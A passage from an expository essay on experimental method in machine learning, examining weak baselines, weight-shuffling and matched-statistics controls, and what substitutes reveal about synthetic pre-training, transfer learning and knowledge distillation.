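A large benefit is easier to show over a weak baseline. Krishna and colleagues fine-tuned their summarization models on only 10,000 news articles, as did Wu and colleagues, because the effect of pre-training is easier to see with fewer examples. With 100,000 articles, the baseline's score rises from 18.9 to 35.1, and the benefit of pre-training on real text shrinks from 16.9 points to 4.0. LIME's recovered fraction falls from 85 to about 63 per cent. On SQuAD, the fraction instead rises from 16 per cent with 1,000 examples to 55 per cent with all 87,000.

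A baseline can be weak because its training set is small, which is fine as long as the conclusion is only about small training sets. It is more of a problem if the baseline is weak because of a setting that anyone could easily have changed.

That may have happened in research on *pre-pre-training*, in which developers train a model briefly on synthetic data before its ordinary pre-training on text. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used data generated from grids of coloured cells. At each step, every cell changes according to the colours around it, as in Conway's Game of Life, but a small neural network with random weights supplies the rule. Each sequence had a new rule, so the model had to infer it from the sequence.

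The researchers measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next token, so lower is better. After 164 million tokens of this data, a model with 400 million weights reached a perplexity on web text 8.6 per cent lower than one that had started from random weights. The improvement persisted in models of up to 3 billion weights, and Lee and colleagues concluded that the benefits "are not fragile artifacts of initialization". But persistence at larger sizes is weak evidence for that, because an artifact may also persist if every baseline starts from the same poor initialization.

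Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, tested this by changing the initialization. They first repeated the 400-million-weight experiment and found an improvement of 5.4 per cent instead of 8.6 per cent, a difference they attribute to details that the original paper left open. The original code drew the initial *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that stand for the tokens inside the network, at random with a standard deviation of 1, fifty times that of the other weights. Reducing this to 0.02 improved the baseline by 9.0 per cent. When they made the same change to the model that had trained on cellular automata, its results were indistinguishable from those of the improved baseline.

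If the original baseline's perplexity is set at 100, the synthetic data lowered it to 94.6 and the smaller embeddings alone lowered it to 91.0. As a substitute for the synthetic data, the smaller embeddings recover 9.0/5.4, or 167 per cent, of its benefit. This is good evidence that the old baseline was weak, but it does not prove that the synthetic data worked through the same mechanism.

The pattern is consistent with the synthetic stage repairing the same defect, since two remedies for one fault should add little to each other. But the synthetic stage cannot have repaired the embeddings. Both teams discarded them after that stage and drew new ones for ordinary text, so under the original scheme the new ones were as large as before. Only the rest of the network carried over, and it might have learned to cope with large embeddings. In these networks each layer adds its output to a running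 signal that begins as the embedding, and a layer with small weights hardly changes a large signal. Training on cellular automata could have made the layers' outputs larger, but Stern and colleagues did not test this.

Their other experiments suggest that large embeddings are only part of the explanation. In a different network, with 336 million weights, they compared three initializations. One used embeddings with a standard deviation of 0.02. Another, the *spectral* scheme, kept the standard deviation at 1 but scaled each of the other blocks of weights according to its dimensions and started some blocks at zero. After 1 billion tokens of ordinary text, synthetic data still seemed to help under the 0.02 scheme but made no clear difference under the spectral one. So if there is a shared defect, it depends on how the parts of a network are scaled relative to one another, and the best remedy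 differs between networks.

In the comparison with the 400-million-weight model, Stern and colleagues kept the amount of synthetic data at 164 million tokens after they changed the initialization. A different amount might have restored some of the advantage. They acknowledge this and say they aimed to show how much the baseline could improve before any synthetic data was added.

In the 336-million-weight experiments, they did tune both sides of the comparison. They varied the amount of synthetic data, searched for good training settings separately for each combination, and gave the synthetic stage extra compute beyond the full budget for ordinary text. With 50 or 100 million tokens of text, both cellular automata and sequences of nested brackets beat the best baseline. By 1 billion tokens, the advantage had disappeared under the spectral initialization, which was by then the best for every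 method. A better initialization therefore does not explain every gain, and when text is scarce, synthetic data seems to provide something that none of the three initializations did.

Even then, the synthetic stage may not be worth the computing time, which could have gone into training on ordinary text. When Stern and colleagues held total computing time fixed, synthetic data never gave a better language model, so there was no benefit to explain. This held even with only 100 million tokens of text, where the alternative was to train on the same text repeatedly. A baseline with no extra training can show whether the synthetic stage has any effect, but deciding how to use a fixed amount of computing time requires a baseline that uses the same amount.

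### A gain that perplexity misses

All of this concerns how well a model predicts text. Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) looked for other benefits in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*. Their paper offers an answer to Stern and colleagues' experiments, though it doesn't discuss them.

Their synthetic data imitated a *stack*, a memory in which the last item in is the first out. The model read a list of operations, such as "add A, add B, remove one, add C", and had to give what was left, here A and C. After this brief training, they pre-trained models with 135 million and 360 million weights on ordinary text, then fine-tuned them on questions that take several steps, each relying on the previous answer. On MuSiQue, a benchmark of such questions, the smaller model scored 3.9 F1 points higher than one trained only on text, and predicted text about as well.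 The larger model also improved on MuSiQue, but was slightly worse at predicting text.

A recovered fraction based on text prediction would make no sense here, because the denominator would be close to zero or negative. On MuSiQue, the denominator is nearly 4 points. Stern and colleagues used benchmarks as well as perplexity and generally found no advantage for synthetic data, but they did not fine-tune their models on multi-step questions, so both papers can be right.

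The gains in question answering also appeared consistently only on questions that form a chain, not on those that require the model to compare or combine separate facts. The researchers then replaced the stack with a queue, in which the first item in is the first out. Models trained on queues predicted text about as well, but did worse on the questions than models with no synthetic training. If the stack data had only repaired a bad initialization, one would expect the queue data to do much the same.

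Shinnick and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for the baseline and reused those values after synthetic training, which if anything favours the baseline. But their main comparisons start from one standard random initialization, and Stern and colleagues obtained a 9.0 per cent improvement by changing the initialization. The comparisons therefore don't show that the gain would survive a better initialization.

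The papers also support different ways of using synthetic data. Stern and colleagues found that models soon lost their skill at the synthetic task once training on text began, and that mixing the synthetic data into the text throughout prevented this. They suggest mixing may be the better approach. Shinnick and colleagues found mixing far less effective for question answering than a separate stage at the start, and the advantage of that early stage lasted through billions of tokens of text.

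## What a remaining gap refutes and what it leaves open

Even with reliable scores and a good baseline, it is easy to conclude too much from a remaining gap. Wu and colleagues gave a network random weights with the same means and standard deviations as trained ones, and recovered 39 per cent of the benefit of pre-training on real text. The gap supports the conclusion that those means and standard deviations don't account for the full benefit, but other statistics of the weights might account for the rest. Researchers have since run experiments that match more statistics.

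### The argument, premise by premise

A *statistic* here is any summary computed from the trained weights, such as the mean of one block. Let T be the set of statistics that the substitute matches. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The trained weights score higher than random weights that match T, and the difference is larger than the noise.
2. The substitute has T in full, and nothing else about it, or about the way the researchers trained it, lowers its score.
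3. If T were the sole cause of the benefit, a network that had T, and nothing to hold it back, would get the whole benefit.
4. So T is not the sole cause.
5. T contains every statistic that could matter.
6. So something other than statistics is a cause.

Step 4 follows from the first three premises alone. For Wu and colleagues, T was the mean and standard deviation of each block of weights. On SQuAD, the question-answering task, random weights with the Set network's means and standard deviations scored about 17 points lower than the trained weights. If premise 2 holds, these statistics do not account for the whole benefit on that task.

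Step 6 also depends on premise 5, which nothing in the experiment supports. A larger set of statistics that includes T might produce the full benefit, as Wu and colleagues acknowledged.

A gap is more informative when the substitute matches more properties of the original. Shuffling the weights within a block keeps every value, and therefore the mean and standard deviation. If shuffled weights fall short of the full benefit, and the shuffle itself did no harm, then neither the full collection of values nor their mean and standard deviation can be the sole cause. But if shuffled weights gave the full benefit, the mean and standard deviation alone might still not be enough to produce it.

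### From two numbers to every weight

Take the block of four weights from the earlier example and arrange it as a matrix, with −1 and 2 in the top row and 2 and 5 in the bottom row. Researchers can keep more or less of it:

| What the substitute keeps | How to build it | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | Draw new values from a bell curve | 0.2, 3.5 | 4.6, −0.3 |
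| Every value, in no particular place | Shuffle the trained weights | 2, 2 | −1, 5 |
| Some relations between weights | Match chosen correlations or patterns | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Every weight in its place | Copy the block | −1, 2 | 2, 5 |

The first two rows of the table differ in the shape of the distribution. A bell curve almost never produces a value ten standard deviations from the mean, but a trained block may contain a few such weights, and shuffling keeps them.

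The third row covers a great deal. Shuffling a matrix keeps its individual values but can change its *spectrum*, which describes how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. The original block stretches one direction by a factor of 5.6 and another by 1.6, while the shuffled block in the table has factors of 5.4 and 2.2. Rotating the matrix at random keeps the spectrum but changes the individual values. The options therefore cannot all be ranked by how much of the original matrix they preserve.

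Keeping more of the trained network can also lower the score. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* includes a retrieval task in which a small network reads 30 pairs of symbols and must then give the partner of one of them. Networks that started from random weights got 11.3 per cent right. Networks pre-trained on copying got 18.8 per cent when they kept all their main trained weights, but 99.0 per cent when they kept only the attention weights and started the rest at random. The other trained weights evidently reduced accuracy, which is why premises 2 and 3 need the condition that nothing else is holding the network back.

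### When "statistics" covers everything

The value of a single weight is also a statistic, and the values of all the weights together specify the network. In these experiments, only the weights carry over from pre-training to fine-tuning. So if any statistic counts, "statistics are the sole cause" is true of every pre-trained network, including one that has learned French grammar. No experiment could then refute the claim, and it wouldn't explain how pre-training works.

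Wu and colleagues come close to this when they describe an initialization that might close the gap, one for which "the statistics of the pre-trained model are a subset" of its own statistics. Taken literally, this would require the initialization to reproduce every weight. They presumably meant a short list of further statistics, but they didn't say which ones.

The claim has content only if someone names the set before running the experiment, and more content if the set is small. The means and standard deviations of T5-Small come to a few hundred numbers for 60 million weights, so it would have been surprising if they had been enough. Shuffling one of its 512-by-512 attention matrices keeps all 262,144 values and loses only their positions, so success there would be less surprising.

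A match is much weaker evidence if statistics were added after the fact until the scores agreed. With enough candidates, some set will probably fit by luck, so the set that worked would have to work again on other tasks and other trained networks.

### How a gap can arise without a second cause

Premise 2 can fail in several ways, and each of them produces a gap even if T is the sole cause.

The match may be imperfect, because random draws from a bell curve have only approximately the intended standard deviation. The typical error is about 0.14 per cent for a 512 by 512 weight matrix, which is negligible, but over 4 per cent for a 16 by 16 matrix, which is about the size used in some of the experiments below.

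The substitute may also supply too little of the right factor, or too much. On SQuAD, Wu and colleagues' network scored eight points higher with the layer-norm weights before attention set to 0.4 than with 0.2. A researcher who had tried only 0.2 would have seen a gap eight points larger, and might have looked for a second cause instead of adjusting the amount of the first. Setting this one value to 0.4 even worked better on average than using all the means and standard deviations of the Set network.

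An ablation can also lower a score by doing damage of its own. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data* added random noise to trained weights to see whether their exact values mattered. In one task, sorting ten numbers, networks with random weights got 82.7 per cent of the output right, and networks pre-trained on nested brackets got 98.7. The pre-trained networks' score fell to 37.9 with the most noise, but only to 94.2 when their weights were shuffled instead. Shuffling destroys the arrangement of the weights more thoroughly than noise does, so the loss of arrangement cannot explain the 37.9. The noise must have done some other harm, perhaps because, unlike shuffling, it also spreads the weights more widely.

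Finally, the settings may suit the original better. For each task, the same researchers picked the pre-trained network that had done best with its weights intact and then shuffled its weights, without making a similar selection among the shuffled versions. This favours the intact weights a little, although it could hardly explain the largest gaps they found.

Any of these faults could leave a gap without a second cause, but finding one does not rule out a second cause. To show that a fault explains the whole gap, researchers have to correct it and show that the gap closes. Changing the layer-norm value from 0.2 to 0.4 closed part of the gap on SQuAD but left the network 12 points short of the trained Set network. Those 12 points could come from another badly chosen value, a statistic nobody has matched, or a skill that no short list of statistics would capture.

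### Matched weights in medical imaging

The method is older than the study of synthetic tasks. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) examined networks pre-trained on ImageNet, a collection of about a million everyday photographs, and fine-tuned on medical images. With roughly 250,000 retina photographs for training, pre-training hardly improved the final result. ResNet-50, a standard image network, scored 96.4 without pre-training and 96.7 with it on a measure of how reliably it ranks diseased eyes above healthy ones. But the pre-trained network learned faster, so the researchers studied learning speed.

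The researchers first filled each layer with values drawn from a bell curve with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Training was considerably faster than from the usual random start. In a second version they drew values from the trained weights themselves, and in a third they shuffled the trained weights. All three versions learned at a similar speed, so the exact shape of the distribution made no visible difference. The researchers suggested that further gains "might have to come from also modelling correlations between weights".

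With fewer images, they also compared final scores:

| Retina images for fine-tuning | Random weights | Matched mean and variance | Trained weights | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 73% |
| 50,000 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 95.7 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 95.9 | 95.8 | 96.0 | Benefit too small |

A closer match can make a substitute worse, as one detail of the experiment shows. ResNet-50 has *batch normalization* layers, which rescale signals using a stored mean and variance. Raghu and colleagues tried copying the contents of these layers from the pre-trained network, redrawing them at random with matching statistics, and resetting them to neutral values. Copying gave the slowest training. The stored values described the signals that ImageNet photographs had produced in the trained network, but the new training no longer used those photographs or the trained weights.

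*What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues, 2022) argued that the earlier study had looked at an unusual case, with large datasets that do not resemble ImageNet. It compared random weights, matched statistics and trained weights for four kinds of network on five medical datasets, with five runs of each. On photographs of skin lesions, DeiT-S, a network built from attention layers, scored 0.576 with random weights, 0.607 with matched statistics and 0.824 with trained weights. Matching the statistics therefore recovered 13 per cent of the benefit for DeiT-S, and it recovered 7 per cent for ResNet-50 on a small retina dataset.

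In nine of the twenty combinations, the matched random weights did worse than ordinary random weights. Many of these differences are tiny, but on the small retina dataset the score of another network, InceptionV3, fell from 0.835 to 0.796, well beyond the noise. A missing second cause cannot explain that fall, because the baseline lacks the second cause too. Something about the substitute or its training must have lowered the score. The learning rate may be responsible, because the researchers trained the baseline at three times the rate they used for the other networks, and the higher rate might have suited the matched random weights as well.

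Matsoukas and colleagues also wrote that, for ResNet-50 and InceptionV3 on the two largest datasets, statistics largely account for the small benefit of pre-training. Their scores support this only for ResNet-50 on images of lymph nodes, where the statistics recovered 0.011 of the 0.012 benefit. On chest x-rays, both networks did slightly worse with matched statistics than with random weights. When pre-training brings almost no benefit, even five runs can't show much about where that benefit comes from.

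### Shuffled weights after synthetic pre-training

Wu and colleagues kept only means and standard deviations, so a few unusually large weights might have been what their substitute lacked. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data* tested this kind of explanation by shuffling the weights within each layer before fine-tuning. The networks were tiny, with two layers, and the researchers ran each experiment ten times. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

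| Task | Random weights | Shuffled trained weights | Trained weights in place | Recovered by shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a paired symbol | 11.3 | 17.2 | 98.9 | 7% |
| Adding five-digit numbers | 59.1 | 61.0 | 87.8 | 7% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers written backwards | 76.4 | 82.9 | 90.1 | Benefit uncertain |
| Sorting ten numbers | 82.7 | 94.2 | 98.7 | 72% |
| Predicting a word in a children's story | 40.2 | 41.1 | 41.6 | 64% |

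On retrieval and ordinary addition, the shuffled weights did little better than random ones, and the small differences could be noise, so keeping every value was not nearly enough to preserve the benefit. On sorting and word prediction, the shuffled weights kept most of the benefit but fell short of the intact ones. For addition with reversed digits, the recovered fraction would be 47 per cent, but the random weights varied so much between runs that a 95 per cent interval for the benefit itself runs from about −3 to 31 points.

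The researchers concluded that trivial effects, such as better-sized weights, cannot explain the improvements. This is right for retrieval, but for sorting and word prediction it is right only if "explain" means "explain in full", because most of the improvement remained after a shuffle that preserved only the weights' values.

*Procedural Pretraining*, a longer paper by the same group, states that performance after shuffling collapses to the baseline except on sorting. Its scores are identical to those in the earlier paper, so it reports the same experiment, not a replication. It also leaves word prediction out of the comparison, which makes sorting look like more of an exception than it was.

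In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained an image network on sequences of nested brackets before it saw any pictures. This raised its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small pictures in 100 categories, from 68.52 to 71.98 per cent. When they shuffled all the weights after the bracket training, accuracy was 69.51 per cent. They describe this as losing nearly all of the benefit, and in one place as eliminating it, but the shuffled network recovered 0.99 of the 3.46 points, or 29 per cent. They don't report the spread between runs, so the 29 per cent might be a real partial recovery or luck.

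They also shuffled one kind of weight at a time. Accuracy was 70.57 per cent with only the attention weights shuffled and 70.71 per cent with only the weights of the *MLP* layers, which process each position separately. The arrangement of both kinds seems to matter.

The closest repeat of Wu and colleagues' method came in September 2026, in the study of stacks and queues. Shinnick and colleagues made two substitutes for a four-layer network trained on the stack task. One had random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained block, and the other had the trained weights shuffled within each block. They then fine-tuned the networks on a puzzle in which ten symbols form a ring. The network receives the ten links in random order and has to output the symbol one, two, three or four steps after a given one.

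Both substitutes learned somewhat better than ordinary random weights, but neither came close to the intact weights, which reached almost perfect accuracy. The gap was largest for the longer chains. Matching the values exactly did not close the gap here either, so on this puzzle at least, means and variances are not the sole cause of the benefit. The researchers did not run the same test on the natural-language questions, where stack training had produced a 3.9-point gain.

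### Shuffling the training data

Several of these papers also report a similar-sounding test, in which the researchers shuffled the training sequences instead of the weights. In the image study, a network trained on brackets in random order reached 67.22 per cent on CIFAR-100, below the 68.52 per cent for random weights, so the order of the brackets clearly mattered.

If shuffling the training data removes the benefit, that does not show that the benefit lies in the arrangement of the weights. Networks trained on orderly and disordered brackets may differ in the means and standard deviations of their weights as well as in their skills. If the orderly data happened to give the weights a more useful scale, shuffling the data would remove the benefit even if scale were its only cause.

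Friedemann, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) drew a suitably narrow conclusion from a test of this kind in *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction*. They trained a network on sequences of overlapping brackets, then on descriptions of 250,000 molecules, and finally on predicting how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water. The average error was 0.394 with the orderly brackets, 0.418 with shuffled ones and 0.408 with none. They wrote that this result rules out exposure to synthetic sequences, or to the frequencies of their tokens, as "a sufficient explanation". Such exposure might still contribute in other circumstances, and the conclusion does not address the statistics of the weights.

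### How much of Wu and colleagues' question remains

Shuffling the weights keeps every weight's value, but it did not close the gap on retrieval, addition or the ring puzzle. In Raghu and colleagues' experiments, the shape of the weight distribution made no difference even to the speed of learning. Together, these results make it less plausible that the gap remained because Wu and colleagues matched the wrong shape of distribution, and that keeping the few largest weights would close it. Anyone who still holds that statistics are enough for tasks like these has to name statistics that depend on where the weights are.

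The experiments do not settle the question for Wu and colleagues' own network and tasks, because none of them shuffled the weights of a T5 network pre-trained on Set or LIME and then fine-tuned it on SQuAD. The shuffled networks had a different design, and most were far smaller. The fraction of the benefit that remained after shuffling also ranged from 7 to 72 per cent within a single paper, so there is no typical value to apply to a new task. The shuffled weights recovered 64 per cent on word prediction, which is the closest of that paper's five tasks to Wu and colleagues' language tasks.

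How the values are shuffled also matters. Wu and colleagues found that the scale of one kind of weight relative to another accounted for much of the gain from statistics. Shuffling within each block preserves those relative scales, but moving values between blocks of the same layer would mix them. Some of the resulting gap would then come from losing a statistic that the shuffle was supposed to keep.

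The gap also differs between Wu and colleagues' tasks. For the Identity network on MTOP, hardly any gap remains. Shuffling would be most informative on SQuAD. If shuffled Set weights scored about 48, the shape of the distribution would be enough to close the gap. If they stayed near 31 and the shuffle did no damage, the position of the weights would have to matter.

Even that result would concern only synthetic pre-training. Shuffling the Set network cannot show what real text adds.

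### What a shuffle destroys

If a shuffle removes the whole benefit and does no damage of its own, the position of the weights matters. But a shuffle changes many things that depend on position. It breaks the correlations within each matrix and between matrices that work together, changes the spectrum, and erases any procedure the network had learned, such as looking up a matching symbol. The test alone cannot show which of these changes lowered the score.

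The explanation that *Procedural Pretraining* offers, "precise weight structure", is therefore almost as broad as "statistics". It rules out only explanations that depend solely on the weights' values. A network might still benefit because it has learned to track nested brackets, or because its attention matrices have acquired a simple pattern that makes later training easier.

The image study gives some reason to take the simpler possibility seriously. Shinnick and colleagues compared bracket training with *mimetic initialization*, an existing method that requires no training and gives attention matrices a diagonal pattern like the one found in trained networks. On CIFAR-100 it reached 70.72 per cent accuracy, recovering 64 per cent of the gain from bracket training, compared with 29 per cent for shuffled weights. Across six image datasets, it recovered between 64 and 105 per cent of the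 gain. Mimetic initialization may help for reasons unrelated to brackets, and it leaves the MLP weights alone, where bracket training also had an effect. But it shows that an arrangement of weights can be useful without containing a learned procedure.

*Procedural Pretraining* tests one specific pattern, the sharpness of attention heads. After fine-tuning on the retrieval task, some heads in the pre-trained networks were *sharp*, meaning that they concentrated on a few positions. Transferring only the three sharpest heads preserved the benefit, while transferring the three least sharp gave roughly the baseline score. The researchers then started from random weights and added a penalty that pushed three heads towards the same degree of sharpness. These networks did much worse than those with the pre-trained heads. Sharpness alone was not enough, presumably because a head also has to concentrate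 on the right position. However, the penalty could itself interfere with learning by forcing heads to concentrate early.

Raghu and colleagues had more success in identifying the pattern. When they copied pre-trained layers into a ResNet-50, working up from the bottom, the first layer gave the largest single gain in learning speed. Many of its filters resembled *Gabor filters*, striped patches that respond to edges at a particular angle. The researchers used a formula to generate Gabor filters with a range of widths, spacings and angles, and scaled them to match the size of the trained ones. They used these as the first layer and started all the other layers at random. The network learned as quickly as one with the pre-trained first layer. The position of the weights within these filters mattered a great deal, but a short formula was enough to reproduce their effect.

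## What a substitute keeps besides the property it is named for

The recovered part of a benefit is as easy to misread as the gap. In the invented example with shuffled text, the substitute recovered 40 per cent of the benefit of pre-training, and the researchers credited word frequencies. But if they shuffled the words within each document, "goalkeeper" would still appear in the same documents as "penalty", so a network could learn which words belong to the same topic. The recovered benefit might come entirely from this topic information rather than from word frequencies.

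Shuffling the words across the whole collection would keep the frequencies and destroy the topics. Researchers could easily describe both versions as text with only its word frequencies left, so it helps to write down what each one does:

| Substitute | Keeps | Destroys | Introduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words shuffled within each document | Word frequencies, topics, document lengths | Grammar, sentence meaning | Word sequences that nobody would write |
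| Words shuffled across the collection | Word frequencies, document lengths | Grammar, sentence meaning, topics | The same, and documents that mix every subject |

The first two columns together should list everything about the original that might plausibly help, including properties the experiment is not about. The last column is easy to forget because its entries can't be found by examining the original. Adding noise to trained weights, for example, destroyed their exact values but also caused some separate harm. The list will never be complete, but comparing two substitutes that differ in a single entry is a good experiment.

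### Shuffling a teacher's probabilities

*Knowledge distillation* trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. An ordinary label for a picture of a cat gives only the right answer, while a teacher gives a probability for every class, perhaps 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog, 0.08 for fox and 0.02 for truck. Students that learn from such probabilities often do better than networks that learn from labels alone. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who popularized the method in 2015, attributed this improvement to the "dark knowledge" in the probabilities of the wrong classes, which indicate that a cat looks more like a dog than a truck.

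*Born-Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues, 2018) tested this explanation on CIFAR-100 images. Each student had the same design as its teacher, so the teacher, which had learned from labels alone, can serve as the baseline.

Their first control shuffled the probabilities of all the classes except the teacher's top choice. The vector above might become 0.70 for cat, 0.02 for dog, 0.08 for fox and 0.20 for truck. This keeps the teacher's confidence in "cat" and the sizes of the other three numbers, but assigns those numbers to the wrong classes. It also introduces a false similarity between cats and trucks. If the order were randomized again for every picture, such errors would cancel out, and each wrong class would get 0.10 on average.

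The second control kept only the teacher's probability of 0.70 for "cat". The student learned from the ordinary label, 1 for cat and 0 for everything else, but each picture was weighted in proportion to the teacher's top probability. In a batch with one other picture, on which the teacher's top probability was 0.90, the cat would get a weight of 0.70/1.60, or 0.44, and the other picture 0.56. Besides removing class similarity, this control changes the target. Distillation pushes the student's probability for "cat" towards 0.70, whereas a weighted label keeps pushing it towards 1.

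These are the percentages of test pictures that the networks got wrong, so lower is better:

| Weights in the network | Labels only | Distillation | Shuffled probabilities | Confidence weights | Recovered by shuffled probabilities | Recovered by confidence weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.84 | 17.84 | 32% | 32% |
| 16 million | 17.69 | 16.69 | 17.43 | 17.42 | 26% | 27% |
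| 22 million | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.84 | 17.16 | 40% | 0% |
| 50 million | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.34 | 17.12 | 61% | −29% |

Furlanello and colleagues write that confidence weighting helped three of the four networks, but by their own scores it helped two, made no difference to one and harmed the largest. The fractions are also uncertain. When they distilled the smallest network again with a different seed, its error was 17.61 instead of 16.95. Using the second result would double the fraction recovered by shuffled probabilities to 64 per cent. The other three networks varied by at most 0.13 points between seeds.

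Shuffled probabilities helped all four networks, which is fairly good evidence that part of the benefit doesn't require correct class similarities. The rest might come from those similarities, or the false similarities created by shuffling might have hurt the student's performance. Confidence weighting provides much weaker evidence about class similarity because it also removes the soft target. If it doesn't recover the full benefit, the cause could be the missing similarities or the missing soft target.

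A follow-up, *Introspective Learning by Distilling Knowledge from Online Self-explanation* (2020), added two controls for the weights. One shuffled the teacher's confidences among the pictures in a batch, and the other replaced them with random numbers between 0.5 and 1. Both keep the weights unequal but break their connection with the teacher's confidence about each picture.

### Are soft labels enough?

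The shuffled probabilities still give the student a soft target, and networks can benefit from soft targets without any teacher. *Label smoothing* takes a little probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all the classes. With four classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target for the cat is 0.925 for cat and 0.025 for each of the others. Distillation that mixes nine parts of the label with one part of the teacher's probabilities gives a target of 0.97, 0.02, 0.008 and 0.002. Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, pointed out that the two methods differ only in what they mix with the label. They argued that softening the target, which discourages overconfident answers, matters at least as much as class similarity.

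One of their experiments used a teacher that had trained for a single pass through CIFAR-100 and got only 15 per cent of the test pictures right. It still raised the accuracy of a small student from 68.38 to 70.65 per cent, recovering 85 per cent of the gain from a fully trained teacher. They reasoned that a teacher this inaccurate could not supply reliable similarities between classes. But guessing among the 100 classes would give 1 per cent, so the teacher had learned something. It may well have learned to tell animals from vehicles before it could tell one animal from another, so this substitute may have kept the information about class similarity that it was meant to remove.

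Their hand-made teacher is a cleaner control because it contains no class similarity. It gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest equally among the other classes. They then flattened these probabilities with a *temperature*, a number that divides a network's raw outputs before they are turned into probabilities. With four classes and a temperature of 20, the correct class would get 0.31 and each of the others 0.23. This target recovered 94 per cent of the gain for the same student, while ordinary label smoothing recovered only 35 per cent. Neither target contains class similarity, so the difference must come from something else, perhaps the amount of softening or the temperature, which also applies to the student's outputs during training.

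Tang, Shivanna and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation*, built separate substitutes for two kinds of information from the teacher. One kept the teacher's probability for the correct class of each picture and divided the rest equally. For the cat, it would give 0.70 and three times 0.10, the average result of shuffling. The other used the same similarities for every picture in a class, which it derived from the teacher's last layer. They also tested a mixture of the two. These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over four runs:

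| Training target | CIFAR-100 | Recovered | ImageNet | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 72.51 | 0% | 76.34 | 0% |
| Label smoothing | 73.87 | 40% | 76.83 | 43% |
| Class similarity | 74.30 | 52% | 76.95 | 53% |
| Confidence in the correct class | 75.08 | 75% | 77.00 | 57% |
| Similarity and confidence | 75.24 | 80% | 77.17 | 72% |
| Full distillation | 75.94 | 100% | 77.49 | 100% |

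The substitute named for class similarity recovers about half of the benefit, but it also softens the labels, and label smoothing alone recovers over 40 per cent. On CIFAR-100, the similarities add only about 0.4 points to the gain from smoothing, while the teacher's confidence adds 1.2. The 0.4 figure may understate the value of similarity, because this substitute uses the same similarities for every picture in a class, even though only some handwritten 2s look like a 7, as Tang and colleagues note.

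The problem with the name is even clearer in their artificial data. One version had 50 classes with no built-in similarities between them. The baseline scored 38.45 per cent, full distillation 55.97 and the similarity substitute 51.90. The substitute therefore recovered 77 per cent of the benefit although there was no class similarity to pass on, and the softening probably produced most of that gain.

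### Evidence against the smoothing explanation

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, found that training a teacher with smoothed labels could make it more accurate but its students worse, which suggests that softening is not all that matters. Their explanation was that smoothing erases the teacher's information about how classes relate to one another.

Tang and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-100, where smoothing raised the teacher's accuracy from 75.39 to 76.69 per cent and lowered the student's from 76.00 to 75.02. But smoothing also lowered the accuracy of students that received only the teacher's confidence in the correct class, from 74.81 to 74.13. Those students never received class similarities, so smoothing the teacher must have damaged something else too. In *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, Shen,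 Liu and colleagues (2021) reported experiments on image classification and translation, and disputed that smoothing the teacher generally harms the student.

In *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing* (Sultan, 2023), distillation and label smoothing usually pushed the student's confidence in opposite directions on four text classification tasks, and a distilled student's confidence depended on its teacher's. Two methods that raise accuracy by similar amounts can therefore have quite different effects on the network.

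### Distillation since 2025

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, made the uniform teacher a standard control. Across more than 4,000 trained models, they compared distillation with the same training procedure using a "teacher" that gave every class the same probability, which they show is equivalent to label smoothing. They tried three strengths of each. These are the best average accuracies for one of their teachers on each task:

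| Task | Labels only | Distillation | Uniform teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, smaller student | 50.3 | 50.4 | 51.2 |
| ImageNet, smaller student | 68.0 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Spoken commands, student of the same size | 87.0 | 88.7 | 89.2 |
| Next letter in Shakespeare, smaller student | 57.1 | 57.5 | 57.1 |

On spoken commands, a teacher with no information helped more than a real one. On ImageNet, such a teacher recovered only 17 per cent of the benefit, so the real teacher's outputs do seem to matter there. On TinyImageNet, distillation hardly helped, so there is little benefit to explain.

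Mason-Williams and colleagues also measured how often students gave the same answers as their teachers. On spoken commands, distilled students clearly resembled their teachers more than the controls did, even though the uniform teacher gave better accuracy. So the distilled students had picked up something from their teachers that wasn't needed for a gain of that size. Where students came to resemble their teachers, they mostly copied mistakes. In the largest case, agreement rose by about 10 points where the teacher was wrong and 2 where it was right. Part of that difference is expected, because two competent networks already agree on most of the questions they get right.

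Why distillation works in general is therefore still an open question, and the answer seems to vary with the task and the teacher. Uniform smoothing is an easy control to run, but new work still omits it. Kang and Kim (2026), in *What Do Students Learn?*, replaced the teacher with a record of which classes the network itself confuses. If a network often mistakes otters for beavers, the soft label for "otter" gives some probability to "beaver". They regard these confusions as a form of dark knowledge. With equal training time, their method raised CIFAR-100 accuracy by 0.99, 0.26 and 0.15 points for three networks and lowered it by 0.32 points for a fourth.

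The network's confusions between classes resemble a real teacher's average outputs, with a correlation of about 0.85. But the method also softens the labels, starts from an ordinary smoothing table and alternates between soft and hard labels. Kang and Kim compared it with two other methods that need no separate teacher, though not with uniform smoothing on the same schedule. That comparison would show whether it matters which classes the network confuses.

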